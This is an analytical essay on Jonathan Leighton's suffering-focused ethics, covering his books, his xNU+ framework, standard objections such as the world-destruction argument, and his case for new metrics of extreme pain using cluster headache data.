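# Jonathan Leighton's suffering-focused ethics: The Battle for Compassion, The Tango of Ethics and the work of OPIS

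## Leighton's two books and the framework he calls xNU+

Jonathan Leighton, a writer on ethics and former molecular biologist, founded and directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), a Swiss non-profit. He has written two books, *The Battle for Compassion* (2011) and *The Tango of Ethics* (2023). His central claim is that preventing extreme suffering comes first among ethical aims, whoever undergoes it, and that no amount of happiness elsewhere cancels such suffering. He defines extreme suffering as suffering so bad that the one who undergoes it would rather not exist. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Leighton's version, xNU+, also gives weight to people's wish to live and thrive, and much of the interest of his work lies in whether those two parts fit together.

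Leighton grew up mainly in Montreal, studied biochemistry at Harvard and earned a doctorate at the University of Basel in 1995, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*. He worked for several years in the Swiss fragrance industry, first on the molecular basis of smell and later in marketing, and then at communications agencies in Geneva with clients in global health. Since 2007 he has been an independent writer and consultant. He has run OPIS since June 2016, according to the It's All About Food podcast page *Jonathan Leighton, The Tango of Ethics*. The organisation campaigns for effective pain relief, including morphine for people dying of cancer, and increasingly for governments to prioritise preventing intense suffering.

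### The theories he starts from

Consequentialism holds that an act's outcomes determine whether it is better or worse than its alternatives. Classical utilitarianism adds a way of scoring outcomes. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Magnus Vinding gives the usual formula, which is to maximise H − S, where H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering. A world with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering scores 200, so it ranks above a world with 150 units of happiness and no suffering.

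A negative utilitarian looks only or mainly at S and prefers the second world. The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* gives the standard account, on which an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. The problem is that an empty world has an S of zero. Häyry (2023) reports the traditional rebuttal in *Exit Duty Generator*, which is that the doctrine morally requires us to end all sentient life.

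Anyone defending a form of negative utilitarianism has to address that, and Leighton has been trying to since his first book.

### "What matters?"

Algora published *The Battle for Compassion*, a 260-page book for general readers, in September 2011. In it, Leighton (2011) asks what matters, what forces drive the human species along its present course, and what it would take to preserve a future worth living in. He looks for answers in physics, biology, psychology and philosophy, with some economics. He included the sciences because he wanted an account of ethics that fits what we know about human nature and physical systems. According to the publisher's description, threats to human existence and the persistence of intense suffering have similar underlying causes.

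Leighton restated the core of the argument four years later in *The ethics of impact* (2015), an essay that the think tank GBS Schweiz published while he sat on its advisory council. He begins from subjective experience, arguing that people value forests and coastlines, but nothing could matter without conscious beings. Because these beings have similar needs, though in very different circumstances, he treats ethics as extending to others the consideration we already give ourselves, which applies the Golden Rule to every being that can feel.

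He draws three conclusions from it. First, if there are experiences that any of us would do anything to avoid, then protecting others from them is an urgent task for society, and more important than economic growth or a museum's art collection. Second, other things being equal, it is better to help more beings than fewer, whichever cause appeals to the donor. Third, because many animals can suffer extremely, their treatment in the food industry is one of the central moral problems of our time.

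In 2015 Leighton followed the book with a 20-minute film of the same title. He told an interviewer for the website of Charles Marlow, in Mallorca, that he had made it, on his laptop, because not everyone has time for a 250-page book. According to GBS Schweiz's *The battle for compassion* (2015), the film's message is that civilisation needs to settle its core values and converge on preventing horrible suffering, wherever, whenever and in whatever sentient being it occurs.

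So far this is a strong priority, but not obviously a theory. In an early forum notice of the book, *‘The Battle for Compassion’*, a reader reported that Leighton argues for "negative utilitarianism plus", meaning negative utilitarianism that still values existence. Another reader replied that a view with any positive values isn't negative utilitarianism. The objection is fair, because if existence has positive value and suffering has negative value, the two can be summed, and the result looks like classical utilitarianism with an odd choice of what counts as positive.

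### xNU+, letter by letter

*The Tango of Ethics*, published by Imprint Academic in January 2023, reads in part like a long answer to that reply. Leighton wrote it after about ten years of contact with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. He had come to think that many of them accepted everyday notions of "good", "bad" and "value" without examination. The second book therefore covers foundations in far more depth: what makes suffering urgent, whether experiences can be added up, what a person is, and whether existence needs defending. It also gives the framework its present name.

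OPIS explains that the U in xNU+ stands for utilitarianism, but only in the narrow sense of optimising impact. With a fixed amount of money and time, a follower of xNU+ wants to do whatever prevents the most intense suffering. The follower does not combine happiness and suffering into a net total (H − S), a calculation most people would regard as central to utilitarianism. xNU+ keeps the consequentialist's attention to results and a few rules for ranking them.

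Leighton had put those rules on slides for a lecture in French, *L'insoutenable légèreté de l'éthique* (2019). More intense suffering takes priority over less intense, more sufferers over fewer, and longer suffering over shorter. Each rule clearly ranks two outcomes when the other two considerations are equal or point the same way. When the rules conflict, as when one person faces a day of severe pain and a hundred people face a day of moderate pain, they produce no ranking. Leighton thinks there is no objective rate of exchange between intensity and numbers, so he does not supply one. The rules therefore give what mathematicians call a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of outcomes can be ranked.

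N stands for negative, the older label for a focus on suffering. The x narrows that focus to extreme or intense suffering, setting aside pinpricks and occasional headaches. This removes a familiar problem for negative utilitarians, who seem to have to worry about every stubbed toe in an otherwise happy world. The framework is clearest at the very top of a 0-to-10 scale of suffering, but some vagueness remains because "extreme" and "intense" are not the same. Leighton places extreme suffering at roughly 9 or above, while the intense suffering that OPIS works on also includes pain that is severe but bearable.

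The plus sign stands for the recognition that human beings need and want happy, meaningful lives. OPIS holds that a workable ethics has to leave people space to thrive and accommodate "some of their moral intuitions" if they are to be useful as agents of change. The answer to the forum reader is that the framework makes room for thriving but never counts it as offsetting agony.

### The two partners in the tango

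The second book's title refers to two ways of seeing the world, which Leighton pictures as dancing partners. One is that of a detached, rational agent who surveys all experience from no particular point of view and finds that some of it needs to stop, but finds no matching need to create more happiness. In a February 2024 Sentientism podcast interview, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, Leighton gave the example of a barren planet in a distant solar system. People may feel an urge to fill it with life, but the urge is theirs, and nothing is wrong on the planet.

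The other partner is an ordinary human being, who wants to keep living, cares more for some people than others, looks for meaning and recoils from doing harm. Leighton calls these convictions intuition. He traces them to natural selection but does not regard them as mere mistakes.

Leighton's central idea is to separate the desire for happiness and meaning from the need to relieve suffering. He told Sentientism that they exist on different levels, and he thinks classical utilitarians over-rationalise when they force both onto one numerical scale. A single scale requires some ratio for weighing flourishing against suffering, and whatever the ratio, enough flourishing will outweigh any amount of torture. Separate levels prevent this. They also let a person value creating happiness as a personal project and still accept, without contradiction, that a stranger's agony has a different kind of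 claim.

Separating the levels does not settle how a person should divide their time and money, however. The 2019 slides include a diagram of "a personal equilibrium" between the thriving, intuitive human and the effective xNU agent. Finding that equilibrium requires trading off the hours and money given to each, regardless of how scales work in the theory. Leighton's separation rules out the claim that somebody's agony was worth it because others were happy enough, but it is much less help to a person deciding whether to take a holiday or donate the fare.

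Leighton acknowledges that reason alone cannot settle many such questions. OPIS concedes that, even in theory, it is often impossible to reach a conclusion without relying on intuitions or arbitrary decisions. In the lecture, he said that the goal is clear but the path is not, and he listed conflicts between reducing the suffering of wild animals and protecting their environment, between minimising suffering and strict veganism, and between euthanasia and prolonging life.

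In *From Ethics to Action*, the last chapter of *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton (2023) offers a practical reason to give intuitions weight even where reason has an answer. Applying utilitarianism strictly would go against people's deepest convictions and make the world seem absurd to them. Thwarted intuitions produce frustration and a sense of injustice. Those feelings are themselves suffering, and if they persist they can lead to conflict, which brings far worse suffering. OPIS adds that people who cannot live decent lives of their own do not make effective campaigners.

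This is sensible as policy, but it is weaker as a foundation for the "+" in xNU+, because every part of it is about suffering. If the only reason to respect an intuition is that thwarting it hurts, then the detached agent still decides, now taking psychology into account, and an intuition that someone could override painlessly would have no protection. In practice, Leighton is already selective about which intuitions he respects. When people tell him that nature is sacred and that nobody should interfere with it, he takes the detached agent's view and asks, reasonably, whether they would change places with an animal in the wild.

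Alternatively, the human wish to live could count in its own right. The plus would then be a second value, and the forum reader's objection would apply again. Leighton's chapter mostly supports the first reading. He writes that everything that matters ethically, in the sense of having an inherent urgency to change it, reduces to suffering. He treats the intuitions for the continuity of life and against causing harm as further sources of suffering when people ignore them. He also states the commitment behind the metaphor, that "existence does not justify extreme suffering".

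Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose concerns are close to Leighton's, treats intuitions as the source of ethical axioms. In *Intuition and Reason* (2014), he allows that a person can rationally reject premises because they lead to a sufficiently repugnant conclusion. On that approach, horror at the thought of ending all life is evidence that pure negative utilitarianism is false. Leighton, by contrast, treats the horror as a fact about people that a sane ethics has to accommodate. The practical argument for respecting intuitions gives no reason to object to a sudden, painless end to all sentient life in itself, because nobody would be left to feel frustrated or unjustly treated. It applies only to the fear and conflict that any attempt to bring about such an end would cause.

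### Doing without "ought"

Leighton has another reply to the charge that negative utilitarians must favour destruction. The traditional objection is that the doctrine *requires* us to end life, but Leighton avoids the language of requirement. He told Sentientism that he finds it an entirely valid view that nobody would willingly have created this world from scratch, but that this implies no obligation to take destructive steps. Since we already live here, he asks which approaches are reasonable.

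Leighton still used the language of duty in the 2015 essay, which has "should" in or near all three of its conclusions. By 2019 he was telling an audience to leave that language behind, and by 2023 he was mockingly calling it "oughtism".

The change stems from the gap between "is" and "ought", an old problem in philosophy. No description of how things are entails, by itself, anything about what someone ought to do. Moral realists nonetheless believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Leighton avoids that framing. When people call an act wrong, he notes, they may mean that it feels wrong, that one should not do it, that it is unreasonable, or that it breaks the rules of some moral framework. Philosophers tend to use "ought" to claim a higher authority than any of these, "morality with a big 'M'", and he prefers to make only true statements about experience. It seems clear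 to him that a state of agony is bad, but he considers verdicts on actions less certain. OPIS accordingly shows little interest in judging people as virtuous or wicked, or acts as right or wrong, and prefers to talk of a continuous process of preventing more suffering.

The most important claim about experience here is that suffering has urgency, meaning that it inherently calls for change. This is hard for the sufferer to deny, because wanting the pain to stop is part of being in agony, so anyone in agony has a motive to end it. But something further has to connect the sufferer's urgency to other people's reasons. A torturer may understand exactly how the pain feels and how badly the victim wants it to stop, and may be counting on both, without being mistaken about the experience.

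Tomasik would say that the missing item is an axiom. He treats "suffering is bad" as a starting point that reason builds on but cannot derive. Leighton sometimes comes close to agreeing. He says that rationality and compassion together give the essence of ethical thinking, and OPIS opens its statement by declaring that there is no meaningful ethics without compassion. On this version, compassion is a second premise, and the argument works for people who already care about others. The job of an organisation like OPIS is then to show them how bad the worst experiences are and what would prevent them. This seems to be the most defensible form of Leighton's position, though it means giving up the hope of grounding everything in facts about experience.

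Leighton still seems to offer guidance. In *From Ethics to Action* he calls it "advisable" to create new measures of severe suffering, and says that we "need" metrics based on what matters. Dropping "ought" makes these recommendations milder and perhaps easier to listen to, but a reader can still ask why to follow them. And if dropping "ought" means that xNU+ obliges nobody to destroy the world, it also means that xNU+ obliges nobody to relieve a patient's pain.

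### The separate self

Leighton argues from personal identity that compassion is itself rational, so that one premise is enough. Most people assume what he calls closed individualism, the view that each of us is a distinct entity that goes through life from beginning to end. He contrasts this with open individualism, which holds that we are all one subject, and empty individualism, which holds that there are only momentary slices of consciousness with no lasting owner. He regards these two as different ways of looking at the same thing, and he thinks both are nearer the truth than the ordinary view. He accepts that people and their experiences are real, but he considers the idea of a self that stays the same over time and is separate from others an illusion.

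The reasoning is then roughly that everyone takes their own future pain as a reason to act now, because they think of the future sufferer as themselves. But no deep fact makes tomorrow's sufferer "me" and a stranger "not me". So I have the same reason to prevent pain in another body as I have to prevent tomorrow's pain in this one. This applies across species too, because the boundary between two selves is no deeper when one of them is a pig. Leighton says that this understanding automatically leads to a concern for all suffering.

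"Automatically" is too strong. Someone who accepts that the person who wakes up tomorrow is, strictly, another being must treat tomorrow's self and a stranger alike to be consistent. They could do this by extending concern to the stranger, or by withdrawing it from tomorrow's self and living for the moment. Both responses are equally logical, and most people lean towards the first because they already care about pain, whoever has it. The identity argument works against a prudent egoist who plans carefully for old age and sees no reason to care about anyone else, but not against a person who cares about nothing beyond the present.

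Doubt about the self also gives no reason to put suffering before happiness. If the boundary between us is unreal, your joy concerns me as much as your pain does. The identity argument shows that concern should extend to all sentient beings, but Leighton needs the separate claim about urgency to show why suffering comes first.

Leighton's own history fits the weaker reading of the argument. He wrote about animal suffering in *The Battle for Compassion* but was not yet vegan when it came out. He told Sentientism that after some effective altruists asked him about this, he became vegetarian, and then vegan not long after a friend explained the dairy industry to him. He already had what he called a pretty strong rational sense of why the step was necessary, and he later wondered why he had not taken it sooner. OPIS makes the more general claim that reason can suffice in principle, but that in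 practice people need empathy and some awareness of what intense suffering is like.

A further difficulty comes from inside the framework. Leighton insists that choosing to suffer for some later good is fundamentally different from imposing suffering on others. Most of us agree, and the usual explanation is that the person who chooses to suffer also gets the benefit. Leighton cannot use that explanation if separate individuals are an illusion. Under open individualism it even undermines his position, since the one subject who suffers in a torture chamber is also the one who is happy everywhere else, and so might seem to be compensated. He has a possible reply, because he also holds that consent changes what suffering is like while it lasts. A runner in the last mile of a marathon and a prisoner under interrogation may both be in severe pain, but only the prisoner is desperate for it to stop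 and unable to make it stop. If that is right, what matters is the sufferer's state in the moment, regardless of whether the "same" subject is happy at some other time or place.

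## Can a happy world justify extreme suffering?

Suppose someone could create a world where billions of people would live in bliss, but only if one child there were tortured to death. Leighton would not create this world. In his own, harsher example, a child is raped and murdered in front of the child's parents. He does not believe that any number of blissful beings could objectively justify this, whether the bliss comes from pills, virtual reality or digital minds.

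Classical utilitarian addition leads to the opposite conclusion. If each happy life scores +100 and the child's scores −1,000,000, a world with *n* happy people totals 100*n* − 1,000,000, which is above zero once *n* exceeds 10,000. If that underrates the child's agony and the score should be minus a trillion, the total is above zero once there are more than ten billion happy people. Enough happy people can outweigh any finite negative score.

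The same calculation applies to more than one victim. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* describes a huge future civilisation in which a small minority, amounting to trillions of beings, suffer extremely and without relief. Vinding calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. He criticises William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for giving great weight to the long-term future, for not discussing whether anything could outweigh such suffering.

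Leighton's case against the sum goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering has urgency. Being in agony includes needing the agony to stop.
2. A lifeless planet has no urgency. Nobody there is missing any happiness, and people could put off filling it for ever without harming anyone.
3. Some suffering is so bad that the sufferer would rather not exist.
4. Creating the blissful world therefore meets no existing need, and it produces a desperate one in the child. The others' happiness does nothing for the child, so it cannot cancel the agony.

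### Does urgency rule out a trade?

A critic can accept every step of the argument except the conclusion. An ambulance has priority over a street concert, but the concert is still worth having. Similarly, someone could give suffering priority, and even count it a thousand times as heavily as happiness, while still giving happiness some weight. The blissful world would then need ten million happy people instead of ten thousand to outweigh the suffering. The urgency of suffering is a reason to deal with it first, but it's not obvious that this also means happiness can't outweigh it.

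The lifeless planet leaves this gap open. It shows that nobody is worse off when happiness fails to appear, but the happiness might still have been good. Leighton (2023), in *The Tango of Ethics*, rejects the claim that positive states have intrinsic value and that we therefore have a "moral obligation" to create people who enjoy them. The critic can reject the obligation but still hold that positive states have intrinsic value. Many people, for example, think it is good when a happy child is born but that no couple has a duty to have one.

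A thought experiment much like Leighton's can also be used to argue for the opposing side. Many philosophers accept an asymmetry in the ethics of creating people: the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them, but the happiness they would enjoy is no reason to create them. Jeff McMahan has used a case about populating a distant planet to try to discredit this asymmetry. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, replies that his argument falls short.

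One way to complete the argument is to deny that happiness is a positive quantity. Leighton comes close to this in his Sentientism interview when he discusses tranquilism, a view associated with Lukas Gloor. He says that where there is no suffering there is no problem, and neither happiness nor emptiness needs changing. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further, reporting that he has never detected an experience of his own that was above neutral, and that even at the peaks of his life he mainly felt relief. If this is true of everyone, the billions of blissful lives have no positive value to weigh against the child's suffering. But Leighton can't easily adopt this view, because he says that blissful experiences make life feel worthwhile, and the plus sign in xNU+ is there to accommodate them.

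Brian Tomasik shares Leighton's conviction about the worst cases. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he describes "necklacing", a practice from 1980s South Africa in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight. Death could take 20 minutes. Tomasik feels strongly that no good things can compensate for this, but he notes that this claim could mean two things. It might be a factual claim that extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness, but if the difference is finite, enough happy people could still outweigh the suffering. Or it might be a moral judgement by the person comparing the two. Leighton's position depends on the moral judgement, although he would prefer to base his ethics on facts about experience.

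He could appeal to the judgment of the sufferer, who has felt the suffering and says that nothing could make up for it. Vinding objects that we can also imagine someone in such rapture that they judge it to outweigh even the worst suffering, so that two first-hand judgments conflict. He answers that we can reasonably doubt that such rapture exists, whereas agony that sufferers judge impossible to outweigh certainly does.

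Another problem with taking the sufferer's word is that agony distorts every comparison, including those between victims. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith faces a cage of rats and begs his torturers to do it to Julia instead. His terror is excellent evidence of how bad his situation is, but no evidence that Julia's pain matters less than his. So if a person would trade away the whole world to end their pain, we can conclude that the pain is unbearable, but we can't infer how much the rest of the world is worth.

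People who are not in agony disagree about such trade-offs. In 2016 the blog Slate Star Codex surveyed 1,090 readers on how they would choose between suffering and oblivion, asking them to consider only their own interests. On a question about the odds of salvation against damnation, answers ranged from certain salvation, which 320 people demanded, to certain damnation, which some were willing to accept. Ball (2023), in *Two Excerpts*, reprints a passage in which Vinding describes a similar choice between an untroubled neutral state and ten years of maximal bliss that also requires some time in the very worst states of suffering. Vinding expects many people to refuse the bliss on these terms and others to accept, at least while they have no experience of what they would be agreeing to.

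That last qualification is fair, and it should make us suspicious of the optimists in the survey. It supports giving extreme suffering far more weight than most people do, but it doesn't show that no amount of happiness could ever justify such suffering. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, endorsing *The Tango of Ethics*, wrote that nearly all of us should give "much greater weight" to preventing severe suffering, and that the book has highly suggestive arguments for this. His position is about the same, since much greater weight is still finite. The absolute version rests on the judgement that it would be monstrous to secure other people's bliss through the child's agony. Many people will share that judgement, but the urgency of suffering doesn't prove it.

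### Pain that people choose

People often accept pain for later gains, as when they train for marathons or sit through root canals. Nobody thinks the gains don't count because the pain was urgent at the time. If happiness can compensate for pain within one life, a utilitarian will ask why one person's happiness can't compensate for another's pain.

MacAskill opens *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by asking readers to imagine living through every human life that has ever been lived, one after another, so that a single person experiences all the joys and sorrows of history. Leighton objects that MacAskill makes this sound like a rollercoaster adventure and doesn't mention that countless lives would include brutal torture. He says anyone reliving those lives would scream for the experiment to end.

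The traveller would no doubt want the experiment to stop during those lives, but might be just as keen for it to continue in the middle of a long and happy one. Leighton's reply usefully corrects MacAskill's description, because a reader asked to imagine all of history should imagine the torture chambers too. But it doesn't settle what the traveller should think of the journey as a whole.

The exercise is also awkward for Leighton because he doubts that selves are separate. If he is right, MacAskill's traveller is closer to the truth than our ordinary picture of billions of distinct people, and trading the child's suffering for the bliss of billions looks like a trade that a person makes within one life.

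Leighton answers by distinguishing between choosing to suffer and imposing suffering on others. This works against the simplest form of the utilitarian argument, because the marathon runner's choice to suffer doesn't give anyone permission to make the child suffer without consent.

But this distinction is weakest for extreme suffering, where Leighton needs it most. Suppose that a woman accepts the offer of ten years of bliss for an hour of the worst suffering, and can't withdraw. Ten minutes in, she begs for it to stop. Her earlier consent no longer helps her, and her state is much the same as the child's. If only the state in the moment matters, her consent doesn't justify the deal, and the deal is as bad as torture. Leighton could accept that, but it would mean that no one can volunteer for truly extreme suffering, because the suffering is no longer voluntary once it becomes extreme.

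A toddler with a fatal but painless illness is a harder case. The only cure is a treatment that causes some hours of agony, and the toddler is too young to consent. Most parents would agree to it, but they would be appalled if a doctor proposed the same agony for the benefit of a stranger. The difference is that the treatment benefits the toddler, who will grow up and have a life. Neither consent nor the quality of the pain can explain the parents' reactions, because the toddler doesn't consent in either case and the agony is the same. The natural explanation is that people are separate, so a benefit to one doesn't compensate another.

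Leighton's framework can accommodate this explanation. He told Sentientism that we get much of the meaning in our lives from seeing ourselves as distinct individuals, and he treats that view and its denial as another pair of partners in the tango. So he can say that the intuitive view, that persons are separate, protects the child from being used.

The drawback is that the argument now depends on a conviction Leighton classes as intuition. His detached agent sees no deep boundary between people, so it would not object to trading extreme suffering for a happy world just because the people who suffer are not the ones who benefit.

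### Ending a world that already exists

Now suppose this world already exists, with the child in it, and more such children will follow. If bliss can't justify creating this world, should someone end it?

A pure negative utilitarian has to prefer an empty world, because only an empty world is free of suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance certain evils. R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958, imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Under negative utilitarianism, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon, because people who go on living will certainly suffer at some point.

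Toby Ord wrote in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". The violence would be terrible, but it would end, and there would be no suffering afterwards. According to Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, Ord was surprised to find that some of his friends in effective altruism were negative utilitarians.

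Smart and Ord criticized a family of theories, not Leighton's in particular. Little published criticism addresses Leighton by name, and the most detailed comes from an Amazon customer who had read both books. This reader found the case for xNU+ frustrating at points, especially on moral realism, measurement and adding up experiences, but admitted being unsure about all of these and warmly recommended the book.

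The "x" spares Leighton some of the objections to negative utilitarianism, since he would not end a paradise to prevent one stubbed toe. His view is closer to what Ord calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, on which happiness can compensate for lesser suffering but not for suffering beyond a certain severity. But the actual world contains plenty of suffering beyond any plausible threshold, so Smart's ruler is still a problem for his view.

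Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. Suppose a paradise has no suffering and a total happiness of 1,000,000, and someone can painlessly kill everyone in it and replace them with new beings whose total is 1,000,001. The classical utilitarian has to approve. Classical utilitarians must also favour ending everything if the future total is below zero. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10 and gave caged laying hens −8 and −7. A negative total isn't far-fetched if we also count wild animals, most of whom die young.

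He also thinks that the classical utilitarian's killing is the worse of the two. We already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such precedent. The comparison seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of the classical kind. But it doesn't answer a critic who believes that people have a right not to be killed, because that critic can reject both theories. Socrethics notes that some negative utilitarians respond by adding human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world.

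### What the plus sign protects

Leighton calls antinatalism an entirely valid perspective, but adds that we already live here and that nothing obliges us to take destructive steps. In *The Tango of Ethics*, he writes that once we exist "we are condemned to dance". He also suggests that a designer who knew what extreme suffering is like might at least have improved the world before creating it.

He is therefore less committed to antinatalism than David Benatar, its best-known advocate, who holds that being born harms everyone. The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism* retells a story in which a pregnant colleague asks Benatar whether he is happy about her news. "I am happy," he answers. "For you." Leighton could give the same answer, but he would be happier about the pregnancy than Benatar is.

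Leighton gives people who care about suffering practical reasons to prevent human extinction. Most catastrophes that could wipe out humanity would cause immense suffering, and nobody wants to die in one. He also thinks technology, properly used, could give us a flourishing future. Knutsson adds reasons that would make even a pure negative utilitarian hesitate to favor extinction. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and if all life on Earth died, sentient beings might evolve again.

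These are good reasons not to attempt this in real life, but Smart's weapon is designed to get around them. It's painless and instant, and we can stipulate that it works permanently, so Leighton's practical case for respecting intuitions doesn't apply to it. Some utilitarians make an equivalent argument, that a moral person would develop a character incapable of mass killing. Knutsson replies bluntly that even if so, the killing could still be the right act, and it might be best for a president or dictator to stay prepared for it.

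Vinding (2020), who shares Leighton's focus on suffering, questions whether omissions are as excusable as we tend to think. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* compares taking a hundred dollars in return for an hour of someone's torture with refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent the same hour. Most of us find the first indefensible and the second much less bad, although the outcomes are practically identical, and he suspects a bias towards excusing omissions. If he is right, it is hard to condemn creating the child's world and then use "we already live here" to excuse leaving it running.

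So Leighton needs the plus sign in xNU+ to stand for a principle, and the obvious candidate is that nobody may kill people who want to live. This would explain why destroying a world differs from declining to create one, since only destruction has victims who object. But Leighton has given up the language of "may" and "must", and he says that xNU+ respects our desire for continuity without placing it on the same level as the urgent elimination of intense suffering. That sounds like a ranking in which the desire to continue comes second if the two ever conflict directly.

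A ban on killing would also still allow humanity to end by having no children. No one would die early, and there would be no later generations to suffer. If people keep having children, they gradually create the world of the first case. If each of a billion newborns has a one-in-a-million chance of extreme suffering, about a thousand of them will experience it. Leighton says that it could be cruel to create a being who will *definitely* suffer extremely. Although no single parent does this, a generation of parents knows that some of its children will suffer extremely.

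Leighton can resist the gentle ending only by giving weight to the wish that sentient life should continue. Handfield's *A good exit* may be the best account of that wish. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. These reasons are real for the people who have them, even if a detached observer doesn't share them. He also expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end, and thinks our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the partial and impartial reasons.

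That is very close to the tango and would make the plus sign a genuine principle. It would also mean admitting that people may sometimes let their own attachments prevail, knowing that strangers will suffer horribly as a result. Leighton could still deny that this *justifies* the suffering. He quotes Derek Parfit's hope that our successors might give everyone reasons to be glad the universe exists, "though failing to justify past suffering". But his own support for survival is conditional, because he thinks only a future built around preventing extreme suffering is reasonable to try to preserve. He also accepts that some futures would be clearly worse than non-existence, and he has no formula for drawing that line.

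## Cluster headache and the counting of extreme pain

It is easy to deny in a thought experiment that happiness can cancel extreme suffering, but a health ministry has to divide a fixed budget among people who are all suffering. To choose between them it has to count, and Leighton thinks health economists count the wrong things. He and his allies have based much of this argument on cluster headache.

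Cluster headache causes attacks of pain around one eye or temple. According to the clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, an attack lasts from 15 minutes to three hours, and attacks occur from once every other day to eight times a day. They come in bouts lasting a week to a year, with months of remission in between, although about a fifth of patients have a chronic form with little or no remission. During an attack people pace about, and some hit their heads against a wall. According to the guideline, 55% of patients consider suicide.

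The neurologist Mark Burish and colleagues asked 1,604 cluster headache patients to rate the pain of their attacks from 0 to 10. The average was 9.7, and 72% answered 10. They also rated other pains they had experienced, with averages of 7.2 for labour, 6.9 for kidney stones and 6.0 for gunshot wounds, though only 25 of them had been shot. These comparisons are more informative than the 9.7 alone, because each person used the same scale for every pain.

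But the patients were rating the condition as a whole, from memory. Diary ratings are more mixed. When 42 patients each recorded one "typical" untreated attack, 69% of the attacks scored 9 or more. When 57 patients recorded 500 attacks as they happened, the median score was about 7, with or without treatment. Many attacks therefore fall below Leighton's rough threshold of 9 for extreme suffering.

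### What the standard measures leave out

Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a weight for their quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses QALYs to help decide what the health service should pay for. The World Health Organization uses disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count losses instead. To calculate them, it multiplies the years people live with a disability by a disability weight between 0 and 1, then adds the years people lose by dying early.

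In the chapter of *The Tango of Ethics* that OPIS has put online, Leighton objects that the QALY treats suffering only as something that makes a life less valuable. All else being equal, someone maximising QALYs will save a 40-year-old before a 60-year-old, and a healthy athlete before a diabetic of the same age. If we add QALYs across a population, four people in severe chronic pain, each weighted at 0.3, total 1.2 QALYs a year, which is more than the 1 QALY of a single healthy person. Leighton admits that this last objection may be more theoretical than practical.

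Leighton objects to DALYs because disability and suffering differ. Anencephaly, in which a baby is born without part of the brain, is totally disabling but appears to cause no suffering. A condition that causes agony for an hour, after which the patient can go back to work, can get a low disability weight. Researchers also set the weights by asking healthy people to compare conditions they have never had. And if a patient commits suicide to escape the pain, the years of life lost can easily outweigh the suffering in the DALY total.

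The disability weight for terminal cancer is 0.540 with pain relief and 0.569 without it. Parra (2024), in *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, repeats another research group's observation that such a small difference is implausible, since it implies that leaving the pain untreated makes dying of cancer barely worse.

Cluster headache has no disability weight in the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY figures, which includes only three kinds of headache. According to *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, these three account for almost all of the impact of headache on population health. At a 2025 symposium in Stockholm, Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, proposed adding cluster headache with a weight of 0.70, close to the highest in the study. Alfredo Parra, a researcher at the Qualia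 Research Institute, writes in *Most painful condition known to mankind* that he told Peres DALYs can't capture extreme suffering, and that Peres was sympathetic.

The arithmetic supports Parra. He estimates that cluster headache patients spend about 74,200 person-years in pain each year. With a disability weight of 0.70, that equals about 52,000 years lived with disability, while *The Global Burden of Migraine* reports 43.4 million for migraine. Even the maximum weight of 1 would barely change the comparison.

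A defender of QALYs can reply that quality weights don't have to stop at zero. Suppose a year of constant cluster headache pain has a weight of −10. Preventing that year of pain then gains 11 QALYs, and a patient who spends eleven days a year in attacks loses about a third of a QALY, instead of the 0.03 they would lose at a weight of zero. Negative weights also answer Leighton's population objection, because adding people in agony lowers the total.

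This is a good but incomplete reply. The existing methods for finding negative weights are imprecise and somewhat arbitrary, so nobody knows whether −10 is too low or too high. A negative weight is also still an exchange rate, and Leighton objects to having such a rate at all. At −10, for example, giving twelve healthy people an extra year each is worth more than sparing one person a year of continuous agony.

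### Three counts instead of one

Leighton starts from the Suffering-Adjusted Life-Year, which a Lancet commission on palliative care proposed in 2018. He removes the years lost to death, since they don't contain suffering, which leaves Years Lived with Suffering (YLS), weighted by severity. He adds two narrower measures. Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) covers time at about 7/10 and above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) covers time at about 9/10 and above. He counts the worst suffering in days because short attacks add up to very small fractions of a year. Twenty-four one-hour attacks make one DLES, or about 0.003 of a year.

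An hour at 9.5 is included in all three counts. Leighton wants officials to read them side by side, because he thinks there's no adequate way to combine mild, moderate and severe suffering in one number. He has the same objection to a newer measure, the WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, for one person for one year, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 8.

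He adds that the goal isn't a major shift of resources away from patients who suffer moderately. This is surprisingly modest for someone who puts extreme suffering first. If the budget is fixed, spending more on a group whose needs have become more urgent means spending less on something else.

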